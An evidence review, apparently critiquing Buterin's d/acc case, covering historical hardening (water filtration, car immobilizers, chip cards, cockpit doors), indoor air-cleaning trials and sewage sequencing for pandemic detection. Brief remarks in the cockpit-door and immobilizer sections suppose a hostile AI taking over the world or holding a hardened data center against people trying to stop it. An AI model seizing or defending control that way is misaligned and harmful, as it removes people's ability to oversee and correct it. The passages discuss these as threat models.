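In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin uses water engineers' defeat of cholera as his model for biological defense. Cholera and typhoid spread when sewage gets into drinking water. In 1892 cholera killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg, where residents drank unfiltered water from the Elbe. Neighboring Altona filtered water from the same river and had far fewer cases. Engineers defeated cholera only where someone paid for waterworks, and it still kills people in places without safe water.

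The best statistical evidence concerns typhoid in American cities after 1900, when cholera epidemics there had already ended. *Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2019) describes the main technologies. The simplest filter was a thick bed of sand over gravel, with drainpipes underneath to collect the water. Later plants added chemicals that made the dirt clump together, so they could use smaller beds. Chlorine kills many of the microbes that get through the filters. In 1908, Jersey City became the first American city to chlorinate its water continuously. The method was cheap. Workers mixed bleaching powder and water into a paste and added it to the supply, typically using 8 to 16 pounds of powder per million gallons.

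In the 25 major cities that Anderson and colleagues studied, typhoid deaths fell about 99% between 1900 and 1940, from 39 to 0.44 per 100,000 people. Because many other things changed in those decades, they compared death rates before and after each city built its water filters, adjusting for nationwide year-to-year changes, the makeup of each city's population and its long-term trend. They estimate that filtration cut typhoid deaths by 36%, close to the 37% estimated in an earlier study by David Cutler and Grant Miller.

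Filtration alone therefore doesn't explain the 99% fall. Anderson and colleagues estimate that typhoid deaths would still have dropped to about 8 per 100,000 by 1940 without any filters. They found little evidence that chlorination, sewage treatment or rules about milk explained the rest. Typhoid also spread by routes that water filters couldn't block. When typhoid deaths in Washington, D.C., did not fall at once after the city opened its filtration plant, experts blamed infected dairy products, among other sources.

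A larger dispute concerns how many lives clean water saved overall. Cutler and Miller (2005), in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, studied 13 cities and credited filtration with a 15% fall in total mortality and a 35% fall in infant mortality. Anderson and colleagues estimate a 2% fall in total mortality, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an 11–12% fall in infant mortality. They traced much of the gap using the original data and code, which Cutler and Miller had given them. Of 410 counts of infant deaths, 79 contained copying errors, such as 771 instead of 1,771 for Pittsburgh in 1904. Correcting these counts and removing five observations affected by missing data from Memphis reduced the estimated effect on infant mortality from 35% to about 12%. For total mortality, correcting the data and using consistent population figures halved the estimate to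 about 8%, and correcting the dates on which cities adopted filters and chlorine halved it again.

Cutler and Miller (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, corrected the clear mistakes and accepted a smaller effect on infants. But they still attribute 38% of the decline in total mortality to filtration, down from 43%. That estimate looks fragile. Anderson and colleagues point out that a 2018 paper Cutler co-wrote has an estimate for the same 13 cities close to their own corrected figure of about 4%.

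Typhoid matters most for judging whether a pathway closed, and both sides agree about it. In the cities studied, waterborne typhoid passes all three tests, although researchers can't fully explain what ended it. The dispute over total deaths is a reason to doubt that clean air would bring health gains as large as those often credited to clean water.

### Car theft and the engine immobilizer

An engine immobilizer blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so a thief can't hot-wire the car. The European Union required one in every new passenger car from October 1998.

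This EU law made a good natural experiment because it applied to new cars whatever their risk of theft. Comparing people who choose to buy security devices with people who don't is misleading, since the buyers may live where theft is common. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) compared theft rates in the Netherlands for 24 car models between 1995 and 2008, adjusting for the model, the car's age and the calendar year. Theft was about 72% lower for cars with the device.

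Some thieves switched to older cars. They couldn't see the immobilizer, but they could guess which cars had one. Dutch license plates reveal roughly how old a car is, and the Peugeot 205, which never had the device as standard, looked different from the 206 that replaced it. Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that theft of unprotected cars rose by 26%, though the estimate is imprecise, and that car theft overall fell by a little under half. The later journal version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the overall reduction at 40%. It also estimates that preventing one theft takes 34 immobilizers at 50 euros each. The total of 1,700 euros is much less than a typical stolen car costs society.

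The average combines very different effects on cheap and expensive cars. In the 2013 analysis, the device cut theft by about 70% for the two cheapest classes of car, which attracted joyriders and people who wanted a ride home after a night out. For executive cars, which professionals stole to sell, the estimated reduction was only 16% and could have been zero. Professionals could steal the key from a jacket or haul the car away on a truck. After about ten years, they also learned to reprogram the electronics and start a car without its original key.

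Van Ours and Vollaard still found no loss of effectiveness over the ten years they studied, and they note that the new method took preparation and technical knowledge that casual thieves lacked. They also warn that if every car has the same device, thieves have a strong reason to concentrate on beating it, which is the shared-flaw problem again. Immobilizers largely stopped amateur car thieves but not professionals. An AI capable of taking over the world would presumably be more skillful than any car thief, so the result for executive cars is more relevant.

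### Chip cards and the move to online fraud

Thieves could easily copy a payment card with a magnetic stripe because the stripe gives the same data at every purchase. A chip holds a secret key that only the card and its bank share, and uses it to produce a new code for each transaction. A fake card without the key can't produce valid codes. In many countries customers must also enter a PIN, which makes a stolen card harder to use.

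British banks finished switching to chip cards in 2005. *Chip and Skim* (2012), a paper on weaknesses in the system, describes how criminals moved to internet, mail and telephone orders, where no terminal reads the chip. They also copied the magnetic stripes that the new cards still carried, so counterfeit fraud rose soon after the switch. The trade publication Electronic Payments International reports that counterfeiting later became "a thing of the past" within Europe but continued across borders. Half of Britain's cross-border debit card fraud took place in the United States, which had not yet adopted chips.

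In October 2015, American card networks made shops without chip terminals liable for fraud that such a terminal might have stopped. According to a Kansas City Fed briefing by Fumiko Hayashi, counterfeit fraud in France and Australia had fallen by 2021 to about 0.1 basis points, or one dollar in every $100,000 spent in person. On the main US debit networks (Visa, Mastercard and Discover), it was 9.0 basis points in 2015 and 9.1 in 2021. American cards kept the magnetic stripe as a fallback, so criminals could copy it onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip. These networks also didn't require a PIN, and their rate of fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled.

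In many countries, the online fraud rate surged right after the switch to chip cards. Hayashi (2025) found in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* that the US rate for debit cards instead rose gradually, from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015 and about 21 in 2019. She suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because they could still commit fraud in shops. Online sellers also had better tools for catching fraud by 2015 than sellers elsewhere had a decade earlier.

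Digital Transactions' *In the Post-EMV World, Online Fraud May Decline*, a trade press report, says American online fraud did boom. Both accounts may be right, because the value of online payments on the main debit networks grew fivefold between 2011 and 2021, so losses would have grown fivefold even at a constant fraud rate.

All of this evidence is descriptive, and none of the chip-card studies mentioned here has as strong a design as the Dutch work on immobilizers. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) attributes a fall in American victims' out-of-pocket losses between 2014 and 2016 mainly to chips. But fewer than 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 used a chip card at a chip terminal, so chips can hardly explain the early part of that fall.

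France and Australia therefore nearly ended card counterfeiting, but not the wider problem of theft using card details. Their online fraud rates stayed above 20 basis points until about 2020. Both countries eventually reduced them with stronger identity checks (hardening) and real-time transaction monitoring (interruption).

### Cockpit doors

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to fit cockpit doors that could resist intruders and gunfire. Early on, though, investigators had no evidence that the hijackers had forced any doors open, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Special Report*. The doors were cheap, at about $40 million a year by a 2007 estimate that security writer Anthony Amore cites in *The One Security Improvement that has Best Prevented a 9/11 Copycat Attack*.

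No hijackers have repeated the attacks, but it's hard to tell how much the doors contributed. Flying's *A Perspective on Cockpit Security since 9/11* lists other changes from the same period, including a new screening agency, armed pilots and the end of the policy of cooperating with hijackers. Passengers now also have reason to fight back. To isolate the effect of the doors, a study would need to compare similar airlines that adopted them at different times while everything else stayed the same. Few such comparisons are possible because so much changed at once.

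The best causal evidence on hijacking concerns earlier measures. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, Landes tried to explain why American hijackings dropped sharply after 1972, around the time the government began requiring searches of all passengers. He found fewer hijackings when hijackers were more likely to be caught and imprisoned, and when sentences were longer. Unlike a stronger door, the threat of capture and prison works only on people who expect to survive and would mind prison, so it would not have deterred the September 11 hijackers.

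Airport security may also have moved some attacks elsewhere. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department research site, summarizes a review in which tighter airport security was followed by about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and assassinations, per period studied. But four of the five studies in the review used data from 1968 to 1988, and other causes of terrorism also changed over those decades. The finding is a reason to look for displacement after 2001, but it doesn't show that the cockpit doors caused any.

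The doors also created a new danger. On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and his co-pilot locked him out. The captain tried to break in but failed, and the co-pilot flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The door was designed so that crew members outside could request entry with an emergency code, but the person inside could refuse, since a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code. This design protects the passengers only if the person in the cockpit is trustworthy.

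Any strong barrier also protects an attacker who is already inside. A data center that no one can break into, for example, would make it harder for people to stop a hostile AI that had gained control of it.

Even trustworthy pilots leave a gap in security when they open the cockpit door for meals and toilet breaks. For about twenty years, crews blocked the aisle with a galley cart or had a flight attendant stand guard while the door was open. According to the aviation site Aero Corner, the FAA issued a rule only in June 2023 requiring newly built airliners to have a second barrier, a light gate in front of the door.

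### How long adoption took

Cockpit doors spread much faster than any of the other measures.

| Measure | What drove adoption | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Water filters | City governments, with public money | From London's first large sand filter in 1829 to 17 of 25 major US cities in 1940 |
| Chlorination | City governments, helped by the low cost | From 1908 to 1928 in all 25 cities, but only a third of all US waterworks used it in 1939 |
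| Immobilizers, Netherlands | EU law covering new cars | From about 1990 to 2010 for almost 90% of cars on the road |
| Immobilizers, United States | Carmakers' and buyers' choices | From about 1990 to 2010 for about a third of cars on the road |
| Chip cards, United States | Liability for shops without chip terminals | From a technical standard in the mid-1990s to nearly 90% of in-person credit and debit payments in 2022 |
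| Cockpit doors, United States | Federal order, with some public money | From an FAA rule in January 2002 to a deadline in April 2003 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since strong doors existed long before 2002 and some cities without filters piped in clean water from distant reservoirs. Still, legal requirements clearly made a difference for cars. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobilizer rose from about 20% to 100% in the four years to 1998, while the American share rose slowly. The law covered only new cars, though, and most of the old ones took another decade or so to leave the road. Parts of Australia and Canada avoided that wait by requiring immobilizers in existing cars too.

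The FAA could move quickly because it regulated a few thousand aircraft belonging to a small number of companies. It required those companies to replace the doors on planes already in service. Water systems were much slower to change. Philadelphia took more than three years after its first plant opened to deliver filtered water to every neighborhood. Anderson and colleagues found that the estimated reduction in infant mortality from filtration grew from 6–7% in the year a plant opened to 16% after five years or more.

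Buterin's critics worried that superintelligence might be only six years away. Of these measures, only the cockpit doors went from decision to near-full coverage well within six years. AI could speed up manufacturing and installation, as Buterin expects, but owners would still have to agree to the work and someone would have to pay for it. A defensive program with only a few years should therefore upgrade existing buildings and equipment rather than wait for people to replace them.

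### Why these cases flatter hardening

Water is the clearest success, and it is also the case with the least capable adversary, because bacteria can evolve but not plan. In the other three cases, people looked for a way around the defense, and at least some of them found one.

Successes are also easier to remember than failures. Van Ours and Vollaard knew of no study showing that burglar alarms, one of the most popular security devices, reduce burglary by themselves. Of the 25 American cities in the water study, 24 set limits on bacteria in milk, and some hired teams of inspectors to enforce them, but Anderson and colleagues detected no resulting fall in deaths. A history that counted every hardening effort would show a lower success rate than these four cases suggest.

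People also acted only after heavy losses. Typhoid had killed city dwellers for generations, car theft had risen steeply in the early 1990s, and nearly 3,000 people died on September 11. Each society survived, learned and then hardened the target. Bostrom argued that this trial-and-error method would fail against existential risks, so these cases are weak evidence of whether people will harden a target before the first disaster.

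Water filters are a partial exception. Cities first built them to remove color and cloudiness, decades before scientists identified the bacteria that cause cholera and typhoid. The filters protected people anyway, because a sand bed removes many kinds of microbes, including ones nobody has identified. This is the best historical support for Buterin's preference for cleaning all indoor air over preparing for particular viruses.

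## Trials: cleaning indoor air with filters and far-UVC light

A city treats its tap water before anyone drinks it, but people indoors often inhale each other's breath before it reaches a filter. Buterin assumes that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, the largest of the three factors in his eighteenfold estimate. Researchers have tested filters and lamps in laboratories, in working buildings and in randomized trials, and the results get weaker as the tests get closer to ordinary life.

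### How infection spreads through a room

People with flu release tiny droplets of fluid containing virus when they breathe, talk or cough. The largest droplets soon fall, but the smallest can float for hours. Epidemiologists estimate the risk from the floating ones with the Wells-Riley equation:

P = 1 − exp(−Iqpt/Q)

- P is the chance that a susceptible person in the room becomes infected.
- I is the number of infectious people in the room.
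- q is the number of quanta that each of them gives off per hour.
- p is the volume of air that each person breathes, in cubic meters per hour.
- t is the time that people spend in the room, in hours.
- Q is the flow of clean air into the room, in cubic meters per hour.

A quantum is a dose of infectious material. If people in a group inhale an average of one quantum each, about 63% (1 − 1/e) become infected.

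Suppose one infectious person gives off 20 quanta an hour in a room of 200 cubic meters, about the size of a classroom. Everyone stays for six hours and breathes half a cubic meter of air an hour. With one air change an hour, the flow of clean air, Q, is 200 cubic meters an hour. Each person then inhales 1 × 20 × 0.5 × 6 / 200 = 0.3 quanta, so the risk of infection is 26%. At six air changes an hour, the dose falls to 0.05 quanta and the risk to 5%. Doubling the flow to twelve lowers the risk to 2.5%, so most of the reduction comes from the first few air changes.

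The equation assumes that infectious breath mixes evenly through the room. But two people talking face to face inhale each other's breath before it has spread out, at a much higher concentration than the room's average, so a purifier by the far wall makes little difference to them. It also does nothing about virus on hands and door handles. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, write that they know of no data on how much each of these routes contributes.

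This gap in knowledge is a serious problem for the fourfold assumption. Even perfect air cleaning would cut total transmission fourfold only if at least three quarters of transmission happened through air from the wider room. If half did, perfect cleaning would only halve the total.

### How filters and lamps work

A HEPA (high-efficiency particulate air) filter is a dense mat of fibers. A fan pushes air through it, and almost all the particles stick, including those that contain viruses. In one manufacturer's test that Hay and colleagues cite, a HEPA purifier removed more than 99% of virus particles from a room-sized chamber in 20 minutes.

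Germicidal lamps leave particles in the air but make the microbes in them unable to infect anyone. The older kind shines at a wavelength of 254 nanometers, which can burn skin and eyes, so installers either aim it above people's heads or enclose it in a box with a fan. Far-UVC lamps shine mainly at 222 nanometers and can light the whole room while people are in it. Biological material absorbs this light so strongly that it can't get through even the dead outer layer of skin, but bacteria and viruses are small enough for it to penetrate, as *Far-UVC light* (Welch, Buonanno and colleagues, 2018) explains. 254-nanometer light mainly damages a virus's genes directly. Far-UVC seems to act mainly on the proteins, which then damage the genes beside them, according to *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024).

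Engineers compare filters, lamps and open windows by converting each to equivalent air changes, the number of room volumes of fresh air per hour that would remove as much infectious material. For a filter, this is its hourly flow of clean air divided by the room's volume. A purifier that delivers 500 cubic meters an hour provides 2.5 equivalent air changes in the 200-cubic-meter room above, and more than 15 in a room of 32 cubic meters.

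Researchers have to calculate a lamp's equivalent air changes from the fall in live microbes. If a room has V real air changes an hour and the lamp leaves a fraction f of the microbes alive, the lamp adds V(1/f − 1) equivalent air changes an hour. For example, a lamp that leaves 8% alive in a room with three air changes an hour adds 3 × (12.5 − 1), or about 35.

### Tests that count microbes

Far-UVC is very effective in the laboratory. Buonanno, Welch and colleagues (2020), in *Far-UVC light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses*, killed 99.9% of two airborne coronaviruses with doses of 1.2 and 1.7 millijoules per square centimeter. The stricter of the two main exposure limits allows people 23 millijoules per square centimeter over eight hours. Spread evenly over that time, the light delivers the required doses in about 25 to 35 minutes.

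Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, tested five ceiling lamps in a sealed 32-cubic-meter chamber at the University of Leeds, with three air changes an hour. They released *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria continuously and sampled the air before and after switching on the lamps. When the light at the brightest spot was at about the stricter exposure limit, live bacteria fell by 92%, equal to the 35 equivalent air changes an hour calculated above. At a brighter setting that still met American limits for skin, they fell by 98.4%, or 184 equivalent air changes an hour. The team estimates that a portable filter would provide 6 to 16 in the same chamber. The bacteria were harder to kill with far-UVC than flu viruses or coronaviruses. But the chamber was small and its air was well mixed, and when the team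 dimmed the lamps to a tenth of the lower setting, live bacteria fell by only 29%.

The 2024 study by Buonanno and colleagues took place in a room at Columbia University where staff were working, emptying used mouse cages. This work releases an airborne mouse virus that is harmless to humans. The team turned four ceiling lamps on and off in alternate weeks over four months and compared 12 air samples taken while the lamps were on to 8 taken while they were off. The light cut live airborne virus by 99.8%.

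That would amount to 14,800 equivalent air changes if the air were well mixed. It wasn't, and after a standard correction for poor mixing the team estimated between 1,480 and 2,960. Even these figures are higher than the bench tests would predict. At the kill rate seen on the bench, the light would have had to be far stronger than anything the team measured in the room. The Leeds results show a similar mismatch. Perhaps tumbling air exposes particles to more light than the smooth flow in the bench apparatus does, but nobody has established the reason. Still, if the true figure were a hundred times lower than 1,480, the lamps would add about 15 air changes an hour, as much as a powerful purifier in a small room. It seems safe to conclude that far-UVC greatly reduces live virus in room air, though these experiments did not measure whether it prevented any infections.

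### Trials that count infections

The most encouraging older result comes from a tuberculosis experiment that Eadie and colleagues describe. Guinea pigs breathed air from a hospital ward, and 35% became infected without germicidal lamps, compared with 9.5% with conventional lamps in the upper part of the ward. This 3.7-fold reduction is close to Buterin's assumption. But the experiment kept the animals away from the patients by design, so it did not test transmission through close contact. A 1942 study also found less measles and mumps among children in classrooms with conventional germicidal lamps, though later school trials did not repeat that result.

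Researchers have published only one trial of far-UVC in care homes that measured infections, and it wasn't randomized. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, followed 635 residents of 12 Danish care homes for six months. Ten homes carried on as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in bedrooms too. The home with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer hospital-treated infections than the usual-care homes, after adjustment for age. The home that also had lamps in bedrooms had 31% fewer, a difference that could easily be chance.

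The home with more lamps had a worse result than the home with the 88% fall, which is odd if the lamps caused that fall. Each lamp group had only one home, so no calculation can separate the effect of the lamps from everything else about that home. The home with the 88% fall also cleaned its common rooms every day, while most of the others did so less often. The count included urinary infections, which air cleaning is unlikely to prevent. The team's affiliations include the company that makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call their results preliminary and want a randomized trial, which seems right.

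The randomized trials have tested conventional lamps and filters, with much less impressive results. For *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues fitted conventional germicidal lamps in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian care homes. They divided each home into two zones and alternated which zone had its lamps on, in six-week periods with two-week gaps, over 110 weeks. Residents had 227 infections with the lamps on and 248 with them off. The infection rate was 9% lower with the lamps on, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 23% fall to a 9% rise.

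Shoubridge and colleagues also report a statistically significant 12.2% reduction, based on the trend in the running total of infections. This figure deserves less weight because they added the analysis after the pandemic forced them to extend the trial. But the trial may have missed some of the benefit of treating a whole building, because people moved freely between the zones and no bedroom had a lamp. Michael Klompas, a Harvard researcher whose commentary Facilities Dive quotes, called air cleaning "an enticing option" but thought the data so far showed limited impact.

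The largest of these trials, AFRI-c by Hay and colleagues, randomly assigned 91 English care homes either to use portable HEPA filters for a winter or to carry on as before. The homes with filters had up to five in communal rooms and one in each of up to 16 bedrooms. Staff recorded the symptoms of 1,158 residents every day. Residents averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter in homes with filters and 1.04 in homes without. After adjustment, the rate was 8% lower in homes with filters, with an uncertainty interval from 36% lower to 33% higher.

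Residents who had filters only in the communal rooms took antibiotics on 43% fewer days, but Hay and colleagues think this was probably chance, since they compared many outcomes. Scimex's *HEPA-14 air filters may not slow the spread of infections* summarizes a smaller trial in three Australian homes, where each resident had a purifier with a filter for three months and one without a filter for another three. That trial found no clear difference either.

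Two more trials could add to the evidence. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan for a randomized trial of far-UVC in Canadian care homes, with ordinary fluorescent lights as a placebo. A registry entry, *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly*, lists the trial as having finished in May 2025 with 550 participants, but no results seem to have appeared. In France, the RESPROTECT trial has put 848 conventional germicidal ultraviolet units in 12 nursing homes. Its protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, explains that some units contain hidden filters that block the ultraviolet light, so nobody in the building can tell which ones work. The homes swap between working and blocked units after the first winter, and the second winter ended in April 2026. The blinding addresses a weakness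 of AFRI-c and the first Australian trial, where the staff who reported symptoms knew whether their home was using the equipment.

### Whether the filters were too weak

Some air-quality scientists think AFRI-c tested too little clean air to show anything. CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports that Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech separately estimated that the filters changed the air only once or twice an hour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five air changes an hour. *Lessons learned from using high efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filtration units*, based on interviews with people in the trial's care homes, reports that staff deliberately kept bedroom units in sleep mode and communal ones on their lowest setting because residents were more likely to accept them that way.

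Allen also doubted that the filters were running. The trial counted a filter as properly used if it was on in at least 20% of checks, and he summarized the finding as "a small HEPA filter that's turned off doesn't work." This seems too harsh, since staff reported that the typical filter was in use on about 97% of days. Marr read a line in the paper about low adherence as an admission that many filters were off, but Hay and colleagues list low adherence as a possible explanation and then argue against it. Still, one resident would turn off the nearest purifier to save electricity, and the evidence on use is weaker than it should be. Nobody from the trial visited to check, and a filter that was on at some point in a day may not have run all day.

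The Wells-Riley equation gives a rough estimate of what the small filters should have achieved. In a room with one air change an hour, adding another halves the dose people inhale. When doses are small, this nearly halves the infections caught from room air. AFRI-c was large enough to detect a halving of all infections, but found no reduction close to that size.

The gap has at least three possible explanations. The homes may already have been better ventilated than that, in which case the filters added proportionally less. The filters may have run less than staff reported. Or residents may have caught most of their infections at close range or by touch, which is plausible for frail people whom staff wash, dress and feed. Hay and colleagues did not measure carbon dioxide or particles in the rooms, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

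If the filters halved the dose, the lower end of the trial's interval implies that room air carried at most about 72% of infections. That is just short of the 75% needed for a fourfold cut, even with perfect cleaning. The calculation is fragile because the share could be larger if the filters cut the dose by less than half.

The critics are right that AFRI-c provides little evidence about five or ten air changes an hour. But Hay and colleagues reasonably argue that care homes would not have accepted more filters because of the extra noise and colder drafts. Even a defense that performs perfectly in a chamber is not much use in a pandemic if people switch it off. The best practical argument for far-UVC is that the lamps are silent and can in principle provide many more air changes than a tolerable number of filters.

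### Skin, eyes and ozone

Eadie and colleagues report that studies in animals and people have found no long-term harm from far-UVC lamps with a filter that removes longer, more penetrating wavelengths. The lamps need the filter because they also emit a little light at those wavelengths. This evidence is reassuring, but it doesn't yet cover a lifetime of exposure.

The two main limits on skin exposure to far-UVC differ by a factor of about 20. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) allows 23 millijoules per square centimeter over eight hours. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) raised its skin limit to 478 in 2022, with a lower limit for eyes. Proponents argue that even the stricter limit allows plenty of light, because it applies to the dose a person receives while moving about. In the Leeds chamber, the average dose was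 less than a fifth of the dose at the brightest spot. Installers who assume that someone will stand under a lamp for eight hours therefore use much less light than the rules allow.

Ozone may be a harder problem. Far-UVC light turns some of the oxygen in the air into ozone, which irritates the lungs. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a second step in which the ozone causes fine particles to form. It typically does this by reacting with vapors from sources such as cleaning products.

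Buonanno and colleagues found no effect on ozone or particles in the mouse-cage room, but they note that they wouldn't have expected one with 36 air changes an hour. In the Danish homes, early readings were below the instrument's detection limit, and the team then began more thorough measurements. Ventilation removes ozone, so the gas builds up most in poorly ventilated rooms, where the lamps would otherwise be most useful. The obvious remedies are to use no more light than necessary and to keep some fresh air coming in. HEPA filters don't have this problem because they only trap particles.

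### What it would cost, and who is doing it

A filter unit like those in AFRI-c costs about £240, plus £27 a year for electricity and £62 a year for replacement filters, according to Hay and colleagues. Fifteen of them, a weak version of air cleaning, cost a care home about £10,300 over five years, or £154 million for all 15,000 care homes in England.

Raising the 200-cubic-meter room from one air change an hour to six takes another 1,000 cubic meters of clean air an hour. Each unit delivers 160 cubic meters an hour at the quiet setting used in the communal rooms, so the room would need seven units, costing about £4,800 in total over five years. Two powerful purifiers at full speed could supply the same amount of clean air for less money, but they would be noisier.

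Far-UVC fixtures have generally sold for between several hundred and a few thousand dollars each. The Danish trial used five in each common room of 78 square meters, or about one for every 16 square meters of floor. The world's buildings have very roughly 250 billion square meters of floor. Covering the busiest tenth at the same density would take about 1.6 billion lamps, or more than 300 million a year to finish in five years. Far-UVC lamps are still a niche product, so production would have to grow enormously, although factories make ordinary light bulbs in larger numbers.

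In *Cost-benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission* (2026), Matysik, Christian and colleagues conclude that the lamps would be highly cost-effective in Switzerland and Germany, in both normal winters and pandemics. But they estimate the infections prevented using a model of airborne risk, and they note that this estimate needs real-world validation. If the true effect were as small as in the care-home trials, the benefits would shrink accordingly.

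Few indoor spaces have this kind of protection today. Even after the first waves of Covid, only 5 of the 91 care homes in the AFRI-c trial were using an air filter when they applied. The true share may be a little higher, since the trial excluded homes that refused to switch theirs off.

The main organizations in the field are still working on standards, technology and research that could make a later rollout faster. In 2023, ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published Standard 241, which sets clean-air targets for periods of high infection risk. The target for a classroom is about 20 liters per second for each person. With 25 people in the 200-cubic-meter room, that is nine equivalent air changes an hour, far above what AFRI-c provided. The standard lets building owners count filters and lamps toward the target, but it is voluntary unless a government or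 a contract requires it. ARPA-H, a US agency that funds ambitious health research, has a program called BREATHE to develop sensors and automatic controls for indoor air. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit, promotes and coordinates research on far-UVC.

### Whether a fourfold reduction is realistic

The table converts the results of the three main care-home trials into the same terms as Buterin's factor of 4. The last column shows the largest reduction that fits within each 95% confidence interval.

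| Trial | Air cleaning | Best estimate | Largest reduction in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | HEPA filters in bedrooms and communal rooms | 1.1x | 1.6x |
| Shoubridge and colleagues | Conventional germicidal lamps in communal areas | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| Kristensen and colleagues, first home (not randomized) | Far-UVC in common rooms | 8.3x | 25x |
| Kristensen and colleagues, second home (not randomized) | Far-UVC in common rooms and bedrooms | 1.4x | 4.3x |

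The results of both randomized trials are incompatible with a fourfold reduction from the equipment used. The Danish results are compatible with a reduction that large, but each comes from a single home. The evidence therefore does not support Buterin's figure as a description of current air cleaning.

The trials may understate what air cleaning could do. They used modest doses of clean air or treated only some of the rooms, and they couldn't reduce infections that staff and visitors brought in from untreated buildings. They also counted ordinary winter illnesses, many of which spread partly by touch. Tuberculosis and measles spread much more through airborne particles, and an engineered pathogen might too. For a disease like that, a fourfold reduction is possible in rooms with ten or more equivalent air changes an hour, but this is still a hypothesis, and close contact would still limit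 the benefit.

If clean air contributes a factor of 1.1 instead of 4 and the other two factors are right, the combined reduction drops from the estimated eighteenfold to about fivefold. At full coverage, that would still stop a pathogen with an R of 3, but measles would keep spreading, with an R between 2.4 and 3.6. Most of the reduction would then come from testing and isolation, which require people to act.

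Even a small reduction in transmission would be worth having if it applied everywhere. Cutting R from 3 to 2.7 would reduce the number of new cases in the tenth round of infection by about 65%, though it would not stop an outbreak.

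## Monitoring data and models: early detection and rapid vaccines

Clean air may only slow an outbreak, so d/acc also relies on early warning and fast vaccines to stop it. Both are interruption, since neither makes the first infection less likely.

Buterin still expects a lot from early detection and rapid vaccines. In the story set in 2042 in *d/acc*, monitoring of wastewater and social media had caught the previous two potential pandemics so early that people stopped them completely. The vaccines that *My techno-optimism* promises within a month of an outbreak would be nasal sprays or mists that people could give themselves.

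### How sequencing finds an unknown virus

Health agencies mostly look for viruses with PCR (polymerase chain reaction), which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. PCR is cheap and sensitive, and laboratories can scale up testing quickly once they know what to look for. But it finds only known targets, because someone has to choose the stretch in advance.

Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample instead. It takes five steps:

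1. Workers collect sewage from a treatment plant or an airliner, or nasal swabs from volunteers. Air and blood are other possible sources.
2. A laboratory extracts the DNA and RNA and concentrates the part that comes from viruses.
3. Machines break this material into short fragments and read the sequence of each one. A single sewage sample can yield a billion of these reads.
4. Software compares the reads with databases of known organisms and flags suspicious ones.
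5. Reviewers check the flags and warn health officials if one looks dangerous.

Flagging a new pathogen in sewage is difficult because sewage is full of harmless microbes. One method looks for genetic sequences that become exponentially more common from week to week, as a spreading virus's would, even if they aren't in any database. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) describes a test of this method on 84 billion read pairs from one city. The test found so many growing sequences that the team turned to methods it could finish sooner.

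Another method looks for chimeras, reads that join part of a known virus to something that doesn't belong there. Such joins are a common trace of genetic engineering. By July 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory had run 892 billion read pairs through its chimera detector, which flagged 413 groups of reads for human review. For *Testing Genetic Engineering Detection with Spike-Ins*, the team added three kinds of engineered, HIV-derived particles to city sewage to see whether the detector would flag them. An attacker trying to hide would be harder to detect, since a virus altered by many small changes, for example, might contain no join.

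The Observatory is now part of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. SecureBio (2026) reports that AI models handle the clear-cut flags, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%.

### How many people catch it before the alarm

A monitoring system is most useful if it detects a virus while few people have it. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated how early sewage sequencing could detect viruses. They combined sequencing data from four earlier studies with infection figures for 11 viruses. When 1% of local people catch Covid in a week, the virus accounts for about one sequencing read in 4 million in the most sensitive study and one in 2.6 billion in the least sensitive.

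They then calculated what it would cost to collect 100 reads from a virus before a given share of local people had caught it. The table gives the yearly cost for one site. Each range runs from the most sensitive study to the least.

| Type of virus and method | Before 1% have caught it | Before 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, sequencing everything | $52,000–141,000 | $141,000–5.9 million |
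| Like Covid, sequencing everything | $144,000–11.8 million | $2 million–over $1 billion |
| Like Covid, with enrichment | $69,000–101,000 | $69,000–287,000 |

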